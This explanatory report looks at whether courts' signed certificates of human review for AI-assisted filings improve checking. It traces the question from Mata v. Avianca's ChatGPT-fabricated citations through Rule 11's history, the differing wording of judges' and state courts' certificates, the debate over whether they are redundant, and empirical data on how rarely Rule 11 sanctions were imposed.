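# Do signed certificates of human review improve the checking of AI output?

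## What does a signature on a court filing promise?

A certificate of human review is a signed statement that a named person has checked a piece of work. Since 2023, a growing number of judges have demanded such certificates from people who use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that writes text on request), because these systems sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. A lawyer's signature has itself served as a certificate since 1938 under Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, which govern civil lawsuits in US federal trial courts. Under the rule's present wording, a lawyer who files a paper certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. People were asking whether signers actually do the checking they promise long before generative AI existed.

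### Mata v. Avianca

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023) traces the new demands to a single lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. On March 1 his lawyers filed a response that cited and quoted earlier decisions, six of which ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers now use the term "hallucinated citations" for AI-generated references to nonexistent sources and AI-generated false quotations or descriptions of real ones.

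Steven Schwartz of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman researched and wrote the filing, but he was not licensed to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what each man had checked. LoDuca had read the filing for "flow" and for large grammatical errors. He had not opened any of the cited cases and, as far as the evidence showed, had not asked Schwartz about the research. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years. Schwartz had worked from excerpts that ChatGPT gave him and never had the full text of any decision it generated. He confirmed two of its cases in the firm's research database. He also looked for one called *Varghese* and could not find it, though his testimony does not make clear whether he looked before the first filing or only before the next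 one.

Avianca's lawyers wrote on March 15 that they could not locate most of the cases. Judge Castel searched and could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to file copies with a sworn statement. Schwartz drafted the statement, and LoDuca looked it over and signed it. The attachments were fragments, one of the decisions was missing, and anyone who read the opening passages of *Varghese* would have noticed that they made no sense. LoDuca had now sworn a statement about the decisions in doubt, after a warning from his opponent and an order from the judge, and he still had not checked them himself.

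The truth came out in late May. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith and imposed sanctions, which are court penalties. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them and write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. Castel gave heavy weight to the lawyers' conduct after the first filing, including LoDuca's lie about a vacation to gain time. He wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

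When LoDuca signed the March paper in *Mata*, he already certified under Rule 11 that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law, so another signature might have added little.

### What the signer certifies

Rule 11 requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign every paper filed with the court, including pleadings (such as the complaint that opens a lawsuit) and written motions (requests for a ruling). A litigant without a lawyer signs personally. The court strikes an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly fixes the omission. Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery, the stage at which the parties demand evidence from each other, but a separate rule attaches a similar certificate there.

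By signing or filing a paper, or by later arguing for what it contains, a person certifies four things:

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment, delay or running up the other side's costs.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them or, if the paper flags them as such, will probably have it after further investigation.
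- Its denials of the other side's facts fit the evidence or, if flagged, rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

None of the four certifications mentions citations. Castel applied the one about legal arguments to the invented cases, reasoning that a fake opinion is not existing law. In *Rules Suggestion*, a letter to the rulemakers, federal magistrate judge Barksdale (2026) proposed a fifth certification, that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. The Florida Supreme Court had just adopted this certification for its state's courts.

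The promise about checking is in a qualification that applies to the whole list. The signer certifies each item only to the best of his or her knowledge, information and belief, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." The signer therefore vouches for an honest belief and the work that went into forming it, but does not guarantee that the filing is right, so a lawyer can lose on every point without breaking the rule.

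### How much inquiry is reasonable

Reasonable inquiry means the checking a competent lawyer would do in the circumstances before filing. Good faith alone is not enough. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, the body that drafts changes to these rules, wrote in its 1993 note that it wanted to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" excuse for frivolous arguments. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), the Supreme Court held that clients who sign papers alongside their lawyers must meet the same objective standard.

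The circumstances still matter. In its note to the 1983 version, reprinted in the *Rules of Civil Procedure*, the committee told judges to avoid hindsight and to consider how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the view of the law was plausible, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. The last factor could favor LoDuca, but the committee added in 1993 that signers cannot delegate their responsibility to the court. Castel dealt with this tension by asking what LoDuca knew. LoDuca knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited, yet he asked no questions. Castel contrasted him with a junior lawyer in an earlier New York case who escaped sanctions after signing a false complaint. That lawyer had relied on the client's signed verification and on what a partner had learned from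 the client, and had no apparent reason to suspect either.

So a signer may rely on another person's work if there is some reason to trust it. Judges have been less willing to allow this for software. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a California lawyer who cited a fake case in a filing and said in his defense that it came from a well-known legal research company's AI tool. The judge sanctioned him anyway. Rodriguez also cites the federal appeals court for New York, which has held that lawyers must read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. On that view, the minimum inquiry for a citation is for someone to find the decision and read it.

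### Who can ask for sanctions

Either the opponent or the judge can start the process, and the route makes a difference to a careless signer.

An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the signer a separate motion that describes the violation, then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the signer withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the opponent may not file the motion. The committee added this safe harbor because lawyers had been holding on to doubtful claims for fear that dropping them would look like an admission of wrongdoing. But it also means that a lawyer who files unread work can wait for the other side to find the mistakes, then withdraw or correct them without being sanctioned on the opponent's motion.

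A judge can also act on the court's own initiative (*sua sponte*) by ordering the signer to explain why the paper did not violate the rule. The signer then has no safe harbor. For that reason, and because the committee described such orders as "akin to a contempt of court," several federal appeals courts allow sanctions in these cases only for bad faith. Other courts apply the ordinary objective standard. Rodriguez considers the bad-faith requirement a mistake and reports that judges themselves have generally started the proceedings over AI-generated citations.

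*Mata* arose in a court that requires bad faith before a judge can impose sanctions on his or her own initiative. Castel wrote that sloppy research by Schwartz would merely have been objectively unreasonable, but that LoDuca acted in bad faith by making no inquiry at all. In such courts, a lawyer who glances at a few citations and misses the fake ones has broken Rule 11, yet may escape sanctions from the judge because there was no bad faith, and sanctions sought by the opponent by withdrawing the filing in time. A signer can therefore stay out of trouble with a much less thorough check than a competent lawyer would do.

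When a judge finds a violation, the sanction may go no further than what will deter the signer and others in a similar position from repeating it. The committee's examples include a reprimand, a compulsory seminar, a fine, and a referral to the authorities that discipline lawyers. Fines normally go to the court. An opponent can recover legal fees only if it files the motion for sanctions itself, and Avianca never asked for any. The firm ordinarily shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

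### Three versions of the rule

Rule 11 has not always worked this way. Its drafters have twice rewritten the standard and the penalties.

| Version | What the signer certified | Standard | Sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1938 | Has read the paper; there is "good ground" for it; its purpose is not delay | Subjective: the signer's own good faith | Judge may strike the paper; discipline only for wilful violations |
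| 1983 | Has read the paper; has made a reasonable inquiry into facts and law; has no improper purpose | Objective: what was reasonable in the circumstances | Mandatory once the judge finds a violation; may include the opponent's legal fees |
| 1993 | The four certifications now in force, after a reasonable inquiry | Objective, though some courts require bad faith when the judge acts alone | Discretionary; no more than deterrence needs; 21-day safe harbor against an opponent's motion |

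The 1938 text combined two older rules for equity cases (broadly, suits that sought a court order such as an injunction rather than money), which the federal courts had until then heard under separate procedural rules. The committee replaced it in 1983 because it believed the rule had failed to deter abuses, since lawyers and judges were unsure what conduct violated it and judges were reluctant to punish anyone. The 1993 revision was a response to a decade of complaints about the tougher version. Critics said that it was too harsh, that people gave up legitimate but novel arguments for fear of a penalty, and that it led to satellite litigation, meaning disputes about sanctions that run alongside the main case.

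Until 1993, a signature expressly certified that the signer had read the paper. The committee deleted those words as unnecessary, since nobody could meet the other obligations without reading it. LoDuca would have met the deleted requirement, because he had read the paper and corrected its style. A person can read every line of a machine-written brief and find it fluent without learning whether its sources exist.

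### What a certificate can do

People who argue for certificates tend to run together three different effects, and a certificate can have one without the others.

Signing a filing can lead a person to check it. The Supreme Court, in a passage that Castel quotes, described Rule 11 as an incentive to "stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing. Signing might remind a busy person of a duty, or the prospect of a penalty might frighten a careless one. The difference matters because a reminder could work even if courts never punished anyone, whereas the fear of a penalty presumably fades when penalties are rare.

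A certificate can also settle who takes the blame afterwards, whether or not anyone checked. In *Mata*, LoDuca could not disown the two papers because his name was on both. The signature was less essential than it looks, though, because the current rule covers anyone responsible for a violation, and Castel sanctioned Schwartz, who had signed neither paper. The person who signs may also not be the one who knows the sources. LoDuca signed because he had the license, although it was Schwartz who knew where the cases had come from. An institution that collects signatures in this way gets somebody to hold responsible, and perhaps some protection for itself, without any gain in accuracy.

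Finally, a certificate can be evidence that checking has occurred. Gabriel Fuentes, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois whose 2023 order Grossman, Grimm and Brown reproduce, announced that he would take every Rule 11 signature as a representation that "living, breathing, thinking human beings" had read and analyzed all the cited authorities. Whether he can safely rely on that depends on who is willing to sign. Suppose that lawyers properly check 80 papers in every 100. If all 100 are signed, a signature adds no information, and the chance that any one paper was checked remains 80 percent. If the lawyers responsible for 15 of the 20 unchecked papers refused to sign, 80 of the 85 signed papers would be properly checked, or about 94 percent. A mandatory signature is closer to the first case, so it helps the reader only if the duty to sign has made more people check. Avianca's lawyers and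 Castel did not take LoDuca's signature on trust, and their own searches exposed the fake cases.

Properly checking a citation means finding the decision in a source independent of the AI system, reading it, comparing it with what the brief says about it, and correcting or removing whatever fails, all before signing. Schwartz at one point asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that it was, but this was not a test because ChatGPT was not an independent source. His search for the full decision was a proper test and gave the right answer, but he kept quiet about the result. Box-ticking is completing the required form or signature without doing the work it describes. A signer can do this without knowingly lying. LoDuca testified that it never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus.

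Outsiders seldom see lawyers checking their filings, so they have to infer the checking from its effects. Corrections before filing, papers that lawyers decide not to file, more hours of research and a falling share of groundless filings (papers without adequate support in fact or law) would suggest real verification. If lawyers mostly treat the signature as a box to tick, every paper will be signed but errors will continue at the old rate. A hallucinated citation in a signed brief is strong evidence that nobody both checked the citation and acted on the result. A brief without errors is much weaker evidence of checking, since its author may have been right without looking.

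## What do AI certificates require beyond the existing rule?

The first AI certificate came on May 30, 2023, three days after the *New York Times* reported on the fake cases in *Mata*. Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, issued a standing order, a set of general instructions for every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, a blog post published that day, reproduces his reasons. Starr wrote that AI systems invent quotations and citations and, unlike lawyers, have sworn no oath to uphold the law.

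Under Rule 11, lawyers in Starr's court already promised that they had made a reasonable inquiry whenever they signed a paper. His certificate and those that followed vary a good deal in wording, and the wording determines whether they add anything to that promise.

### The wording of five certificates

Judge Starr's first order was about a filing that the lawyer had already written, but he soon changed the certificate to the future tense. In the later version, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, the lawyer certifies either that generative AI will draft no portion of any filing in the case or that a human being will check any AI-drafted language against print reporters (bound volumes of decisions) or traditional legal databases. Lawyers sign once, when they enter the case, and do not have to say which alternative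 applies. The signature is no evidence that anyone checked a particular brief, because the lawyer usually signs before the brief exists.

Vernon Broderick, a judge in the federal court that heard *Mata*, requires parties to disclose, for each filing, any use of generative AI in preparing it (Broderick, 2025, *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases*). If AI helped draft the filing, they must also certify in it that they have independently verified the AI-drafted portions.

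On May 19, 2026, the chief judge of the state trial courts in Miami-Dade County, Florida, issued an order, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, 2026). It required anyone who filed AI-generated content to certify that they had verified all AI-drafted language and every citation to the law or the record (the documents and evidence in the case). Nine days later, the Supreme Court of Florida replaced such local orders with a new clause in Rule 2.515, its statewide rule on signatures (*In re*, 2026). Since June 15, everyone who signs a court paper in Florida represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," whether or not AI was used to prepare the paper.

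On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit in Denver became the first federal appeals court to approve a certificate, which it will apply from January 1, 2027. The rule covers filings prepared with AI, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) and РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news agency report that draws on Reuters and court materials.

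| Certificate | Who signs | Trigger | What the signer certifies | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starr, 2023 | Lawyers and, since a revision, people without lawyers; once per case | Entering a case | AI will draft nothing, or a human will check what it drafts | Judge strikes the filings of anyone who has not filed the certificate |
| Broderick, October 2025 | Any party, with or without a lawyer; each document | Use of generative AI | AI use; a check of AI-drafted portions, including citations and quotations; compliance with Rule 11 | Sanctions, striking, other remedies |
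| Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida, May 2026 | Lawyers and people without lawyers; each filing | Generative AI produced content in the filing | AI use; a check of every citation and of all AI-drafted language | Striking, dismissal, fines, contempt, referral to the Florida Bar |
| Supreme Court of Florida, June 2026 | Every signer | Every filing | Has read the paper; good grounds; no purpose of delay; authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, contempt, striking, dismissal, costs and legal fees |
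| Tenth Circuit, January 2027 | Lawyers and people without lawyers | Use of AI | A human has verified that authorities exist, that quotations are accurate and that decisions support the arguments | Loss of the affected argument, striking, loss of the appeal, fines, legal fees, discipline |

Florida's clause on authorities is stricter than Rule 11, which limits all four of its certifications to what the signer believes after reasonable inquiry. In Florida's Rule 2.515, similar words about the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief" apply only to the clause on good grounds, and the clause on authorities has no such limit. A lawyer who checks carefully but misses one fake case has therefore made an untrue representation, although the judge may decide not to punish it. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real decision that does not support the argument. The Tenth Circuit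 expressly requires someone to check for that.

The rules also differ on who must do the checking. Starr accepts a check by any human being. Broderick's model form, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has three boxes: the signer reviewed the filing for accuracy, someone under the signer's supervision did, or nobody did, which violates his rules, according to the form. The form also has blank lines for the steps taken to verify authorities and facts. LoDuca, who signed for his colleague Schwartz in *Mata*, could not have filled in those lines without asking him how he had checked the cases.

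In Colorado, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) goes further and requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign its certificate, which would have applied to Schwartz as well. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín in California puts the duty on the lead trial lawyer alone. Maura Grossman objected in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* that in large cases this is not the person who usually checks the citations.

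Any rule that depends on AI use must define what counts as AI. Broderick exempts information gathered with AI built into legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The Miami order exempted routine research on AI legal platforms, as well as grammar and spelling tools, yet its list of generative AI programs included Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's drafting assistant. These exemptions can leave some AI errors outside the certificate requirement. Under Broderick's, the California lawyer whose fake case came from a legal research company's AI tool might not have needed a certificate for it, though Rule 11 would still have applied.

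### One brief under four types of rule

Suppose a lawyer's brief cites 20 decisions. The lawyer found and read 12 of them, copied three from a colleague's old brief without opening them, and got the last five from a section that ChatGPT drafted. ChatGPT also wrote a summary of the facts, with two references to the record. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry into the whole brief. If that means reading everything the brief cites, the lawyer still has eight decisions to read.

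Under a pure disclosure requirement, the lawyer adds a sentence about ChatGPT and does no further checking. Magistrate Judge Fuentes's 2023 order in Illinois, for example, asked filers to name the tool and say how they had used it, but relied on the Rule 11 signature for accuracy. The disclosure may still be useful, since it shows the judge and the opponent where to look first.

Broderick's rule is an example of the second type, verification of the AI-assisted parts. Under it, the lawyer must confirm the five decisions from ChatGPT, any quotations from them, and the two references to the record. The certificate does not cover the three copied citations. If the colleague had taken those from ChatGPT a year earlier, the lawyer could sign the certificate in good faith and still cite a fake case.

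Florida's new clause requires lawyers to verify all citations to legal authorities, whatever their origin. The lawyer must verify all 20, which in practice means opening the eight unread ones, but need not mention ChatGPT or decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI. The clause doesn't cover the two references to the record. The Miami certificate covered both kinds of citation, as does an order that Judge Michael Baylson issued in Pennsylvania in June 2023, but those duties apply only if the filer has used AI. A lawyer who didn't use AI could therefore copy the colleague's three cases without certifying anything.

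The last type of certificate states that no AI was used. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that the federal trial court for western North Carolina requires one with every brief. To sign it truthfully, the lawyer would have to discard ChatGPT's section and its summary of the facts and write both again. The statement would then be true even if the lawyer still hadn't opened the three copied decisions.

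So only the all-citations type requires the lawyer to certify all eight unread decisions, and only Florida's version does so without a preliminary question about AI. Many certificates mix the types. In June 2026 Judge Ernest Gonzalez (2026) of the Western District of Texas required a certificate that combines disclosure, verification of the AI-assisted parts, and a promise that using the tool had not exposed confidential information. The promise and the duty to disclose go beyond Rule 11, while the duty to check citations mostly restates the rule in plainer words.

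### The redundancy argument

Grossman, Grimm and Brown based their case against the first orders mainly on this overlap. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* they argue that a person who takes cases from an AI system without confirming them has plainly not made a reasonable inquiry, and that a person who takes facts from one without confirming them is asserting them without evidence. The certificate required in discovery covers careless AI use at that stage. Lawyers also have professional duties, which most US states model on the American Bar Association's rules. They must be competent, which includes understanding the risks of the technology they use. They may not make false statements to a court or reveal clients' information, for instance by typing it into a public chatbot. A judge can refer a lawyer who breaks these rules to the licensing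 authorities, who can end the lawyer's career.

They therefore conclude that if the existing penalties do not deter careless lawyers, it is hard to see what a further order could achieve, since those penalties are at least as severe as any a judge could attach to a standing order.

Grossman, Grimm and Brown also described drawbacks of the orders. Some orders left it unclear whether a lawyer had to report using Grammarly, or a legal database with AI features that posed no risk of fake citations. Orders varied from judge to judge, so lawyers could break one just by not noticing it. Disclosure might reveal a lawyer's strategy, and the orders might scare people away from useful tools. The three predicted that word processors and search engines would soon contain generative AI, and they wanted procedural rules that did not depend on current technology. They preferred public warnings or, if a court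 felt it needed a rule, a single one for all its judges, adopted after public comment.

Nicole Black, a lawyer and columnist, made the argument more bluntly after Florida changed its rule. In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) points out that lawyers have always filed briefs with wrong citations, but that judges used to assume the writer had read the cases and made a mistake. She calls reading a submission before signing it "lawyering 101" and says a rule that authorities must exist "borders on absurd." She would educate lawyers and punish the negligent under courts' existing rules.

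The argument is hard to fault as a description of lawyers' duties. Castel needed no AI certificate to sanction LoDuca and Schwartz. Judge Parker, who sits in the same court as Broderick, requires no extra certificate either. Under her notice, *Use of Generative AI* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York), a Rule 11 signature already certifies that the signer has verified all cited sources.

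The conclusion about deterrence is weaker. It assumes that lawyers cite fake cases because they think the penalty is worth risking, but LoDuca said he did not suspect the cases were fake. A heavier penalty does little to deter a lawyer who doesn't suspect a problem, though a warning on the certificate form might prompt that lawyer to check.

### Replies to the argument

Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, defends his own order on roughly this ground. He told Law360 that lawyers kept trying to avoid sanctions by saying they hadn't known that generative AI could produce false information, and he saw the order as a way to educate them. But a court can educate people without making them sign a certificate, as New York's state courts chose to do in 2026. The model rule reproduced by LexBlog (2026) contains a warning about fictitious citations and a reminder of what a filer's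 signature already certifies. Grossman, Grimm and Brown don't object to such warnings. The case for a certificate has to be that people pay more attention to a warning when they must sign it, which can't be determined from the wording because it depends on how people behave.

The argument has a gap for self-represented litigants, who conduct a case without a lawyer. Rule 11 binds them, but the professional rules do not, and no licensing body can discipline them. Many have never heard of a reasonable inquiry. Starr's first order covered only lawyers, but he later extended it to self-represented litigants. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas's *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, from April 2025, cites these litigants' reliance on AI as one of its reasons. That district's general rule on checking AI output originally applied only to them, and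 Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes the plan to extend it to everyone.

Grossman, Grimm and Brown concede part of this. They see no problem with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help, since some authorities already require them to disclose help from a lawyer who has not formally joined the case. But disclosure is much easier for these litigants than verification. The three also note that people without lawyers may never have access to the paid databases that lawyers use, and Starr accepts only two sources for checking, one of which is a traditional legal database. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University suggested to Law360 that judges could check these litigants' citations themselves with the research tools courts already have.

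The best reply, in principle, is that a specific duty is easier to enforce. To sanction someone under Rule 11, a judge has to decide what inquiry was reasonable in the circumstances, and in some courts a judge acting on their own initiative must also find bad faith. The signer of the Miami certificate stated that he or she had "read and verified the accuracy of every citation," so one nonexistent case is enough to prove the statement untrue. A lawyer who signed it knowing that nobody had checked the citations would have trouble claiming mere carelessness. The Miami order, Broderick's rule and the Florida rule also lack anything like Rule 11's 21-day safe harbor.

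Judges have punished fake citations without this help, however. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit used its existing powers to order a litigant to produce copies of eleven cases from her brief or explain how nonexistent ones had got into it. The Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) reports a penalty that the same court imposed in February under the ordinary ban on frivolous arguments, nine months before it approved its certificate. The problem in both cases was that the filer had not checked the citations beforehand.

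A specific duty also gives the parties a new dispute over whether a filer used AI at all, which has no necessary connection with whether the filing is right. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these orders, records an early example. In December 2025, Broderick had the parties in a tax case submit declarations identifying which of their papers, if any, they had prepared with generative AI. Florida's clause avoids that dispute because it applies whether or not a filer used AI.

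### Courts that declined or changed their minds

The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above Starr's, considered a certificate three years before the Tenth adopted one. LawNext (2023) reported that November that the proposal would have required filers to certify either that they had not used AI to draft the document or that a human had reviewed it for accuracy. The Texas Lawbook quotes the proposed form, which had a box for each answer. The court could have struck the document and sanctioned the signer for a material misrepresentation. According to Law360, some lawyers called the rule unnecessary and others said it did not go far enough. One critic in The Texas Lawbook thought the rule was largely redundant and likely to invite satellite litigation. The court dropped the proposal in 2024.

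Fuentes withdrew his disclosure order almost a year after he issued it. According to Law360, he told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting that the order was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome. His decision is some evidence against disclosure orders, because he had tried one himself, but it is weaker evidence against verification certificates, which his order never required.

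The Supreme Court of Florida also ended disclosure orders, while strengthening the duty to check. In an accompanying order, the chief justice called the local rules reasonable and objected only that they had become a patchwork. From June 15, 2026, no Florida court may require its own disclosure or certificate about AI, so the Miami version lasted less than four weeks. The result resembles the single, technology-neutral rule that Grossman, Grimm and Brown had recommended, although the justices adopted it before inviting comments.

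The Tenth Circuit went ahead with its proposal after hearing the redundancy argument. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters interview, reports that the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers must already check their papers but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had properly checked. That is good evidence that some filers were not meeting the existing duty, but they may not obey a second statement of it either. The proposal drew only a few comments and far less opposition than the Fifth Circuit had met.

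Approaches differ even within the Tenth Circuit. Its Bankruptcy Appellate Panel relies on the bankruptcy courts' equivalent of Rule 11. If a filing is inaccurate because of apparent AI use, the panel strikes it and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected one.

### How far the rules have spread

In February 2024 Law360 counted 23 standing orders on AI from federal trial judges, about 2 percent of the more than 1,600 on the bench. More than a third dated from the three months after the news of *Mata* broke. Growth then slowed, and Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* found only a handful of additions in the first part of 2025.

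The 2024 count is now out of date, and a new one would be hard to make because the rules are scattered among judges' personal instructions, district rules and state orders, and some have replaced others. The rules have certainly spread beyond the few judges who started them. Yeary (2026) describes Texas federal judges who use certificates much like Starr's. Court systems have also begun to act. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that in June 2026 Connecticut's state judges told filers to verify all citations and evidence that generative AI produces, with penalties that can end a case. The Oklahoma City Focal's *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* (2026) reports that two county courts in Oklahoma followed in November. New York's state courts decided against a certificate, but a bill in the legislature would require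 one. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, anyone who drafted a paper with generative AI would have to attach an affidavit that a human had reviewed the source material and verified the content.

Canadian courts leaned toward disclosure from the start. In June 2023 the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba told filers to indicate how they had used AI, and three days later the Supreme Court of Yukon asked them to name the tool and its purpose. Canada's Federal Court issued a notice in December 2023, revised in May 2024, requiring parties to declare any AI-generated content at the start of a document. In England and Wales, the High Court relied on existing duties rather than creating a certificate when it dealt with fake citations in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. It held that lawyers already have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources, and warned that those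 who fail to do so could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

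## How often were careless signatures punished under Rule 11?

For its first 45 years, Rule 11 was almost never enforced. *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions* (Kassin, 1985) cites a search of reported cases (those with opinions in the published law reports) from 1938 to 1976. It found only 19 in which anyone had filed a Rule 11 motion. Judges found violations in 11 of them and disciplined lawyers in three. One court made the lawyers pay the other side's expenses. Another disbarred a lawyer, but an appeals court reversed the order on due process grounds. The third had the lawyer's name "indexed" so that it could find the name easily if there was more trouble.

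Sanctions became far more common after the 1983 revision, which required judges to impose one whenever they found a violation. Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (1993), compare the three reported sanctions of the early period with 379 between 1983 and 1989. The second figure actually covers opinions published from 1984 through 1989, or about 63 sanctions a year, compared with one every 13 years before. Kritzer and Zemans warn that reported cases can give a very distorted picture, but they still find a difference this large striking.

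This doesn't mean a careless signer now ran much risk. Measuring that risk required counting the sanctions missing from the law reports and the cases in which nobody asked for sanctions.

### Why published opinions mislead

The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) reports such a count. The Center, which does research for the federal courts, made it for the Advisory Committee, which was considering whether to revise the rule again. In the case files of five districts, the Center's researchers found 769 rulings on requests for sanctions in about three and a half years. They also collected published opinions, and found only 66 on Rule 11 from the same districts in seven years.

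Publication depends on the habits of individual judges and courts. Two districts, southern New York and northern Illinois, produced 38 percent of the Rule 11 opinions that trial judges published from 1984 to 1989, and ten judges wrote a fifth of them. *The Rule 11 Sanctioning Process* (Willging 1988), an earlier study for the Center, suggests that judges published many of the early opinions to deter other lawyers and to settle what the rule required. An opinion that imposes a penalty presumably serves both purposes better than one that denies a motion in two lines.

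The published opinions leave out most of the sanctions, but they overstate how likely judges were to impose one when asked. Judges imposed sanctions in 43 percent of the published decisions, but in only 27 percent of the rulings in the case files.

### The five-district study

The Center chose Arizona, the District of Columbia, northern Georgia, eastern Michigan and western Texas because they kept their dockets (the official lists of everything filed in each case) on computer. The researchers warn that these five districts may not represent the whole country. The study covered every civil case filed since January 1987 in four of the districts, and since June 1988 in eastern Michigan. The researchers searched the dockets in the spring and summer of 1990. They then read the file of each case in which an opponent had asked for Rule 11 sanctions or a judge had raised them.

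Of the 55,328 cases, 980 (1.8 percent) involved Rule 11 in this way. Many of the cases were still open, so the final share would be higher. The researchers estimated it with a life table, which accounts for each case's age and its age when the first request for sanctions arrived. They projected that between 2.0 and 3.1 percent of cases would involve Rule 11 within a little over three years of filing, or within 22 months in eastern Michigan, where the records were newer. The Center's final report gives the figures for each district.

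| District | Civil cases | Cases with Rule 11 activity | Projected share of cases | Rulings on sanctions | Rulings that imposed sanctions | Imposition rate | Median fee award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 10,776 | 182 | 2.2% | 168 | 44 | 26% | $2,750 |
| District of Columbia | 11,695 | 175 | 2.0% | 109 | 22 | 20% | $3,776 |
| Northern Georgia | 11,809 | 166 | 2.0% | 167 | 42 | 25% | $1,601 |
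| Eastern Michigan | 10,946 | 204 | 2.4% | 134 | 41 | 31% | $1,000 |
| Western Texas | 10,102 | 253 | 3.1% | 191 | 56 | 29% | $1,542 |
| All five | 55,328 | 980 | | 769 | 205 | 27% | |

Opponents started about 95 percent of Rule 11 proceedings, and judges started the rest on their own initiative. Of roughly 1,260 motions and orders, 769 had led to a ruling by the time of the search. Another 342 never got a ruling, even though the judge had resolved the underlying dispute or the case had ended. The remaining 152 were still pending.

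Dividing the 205 sanctions by the 55,328 cases gives 0.37 per 100, or one sanction for every 270 cases. Willging had made a rougher estimate of one sanction for every 280 filings. He compared the average of 1.62 Rule 11 sanctions a year that judges had reported to Kassin with the average judge's yearly caseload, weighted for difficulty. He suspected that this rate was too high, because judges who used Rule 11 were probably more willing to answer Kassin's question, but the rate from the case files is almost the same.

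The rate from the files is too low, since some of the pending requests would succeed and some of the open cases would produce new requests. Sanctions still look rare after a rough correction. About 18 percent of resolved requests had ended in a sanction. If the pending requests succeeded at the same rate, they would add 28 sanctions. If the number of cases with Rule 11 activity then rose to the level that the Center projected, and the additional cases led to sanctions as often as the others, the total would be about 305 sanctions, or 0.55 per 100 cases (one in 180).

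A single signature was much less likely to lead to a sanction than a whole case was, because the rule applied to each signed paper and a lawsuit can contain dozens. If the average case had 20 signed papers, one sanction for every 270 cases would mean one for every 5,400 signatures.

### How many violations went unpunished

Most of those signed papers were presumably sound, so a low rate of sanctions doesn't prove that judges left careless signers unpunished. To show that, we would need to know how many papers broke the rule. The nearest thing to a count comes from a survey that the Center sent to all 751 federal trial judges in November 1990, and 583 replied. It asked them to estimate how many cases with lawyers on both sides had involved a groundless paper in the past year, which it defined as a paper that did not meet the requirements of Rule 11.

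The median number of cases in which judges had seen groundless papers was between six and ten, and the median number of sanctions orders they recalled issuing in the same year was two. The rule then required a sanction for every violation, but on these figures the typical judge imposed one in between a fifth and a third of the cases where he or she had seen a violation. Only 6 percent of judges had seen no groundless papers, but 27 percent had issued no sanctions, so about a fifth of the judges must have seen violations and punished none of them.

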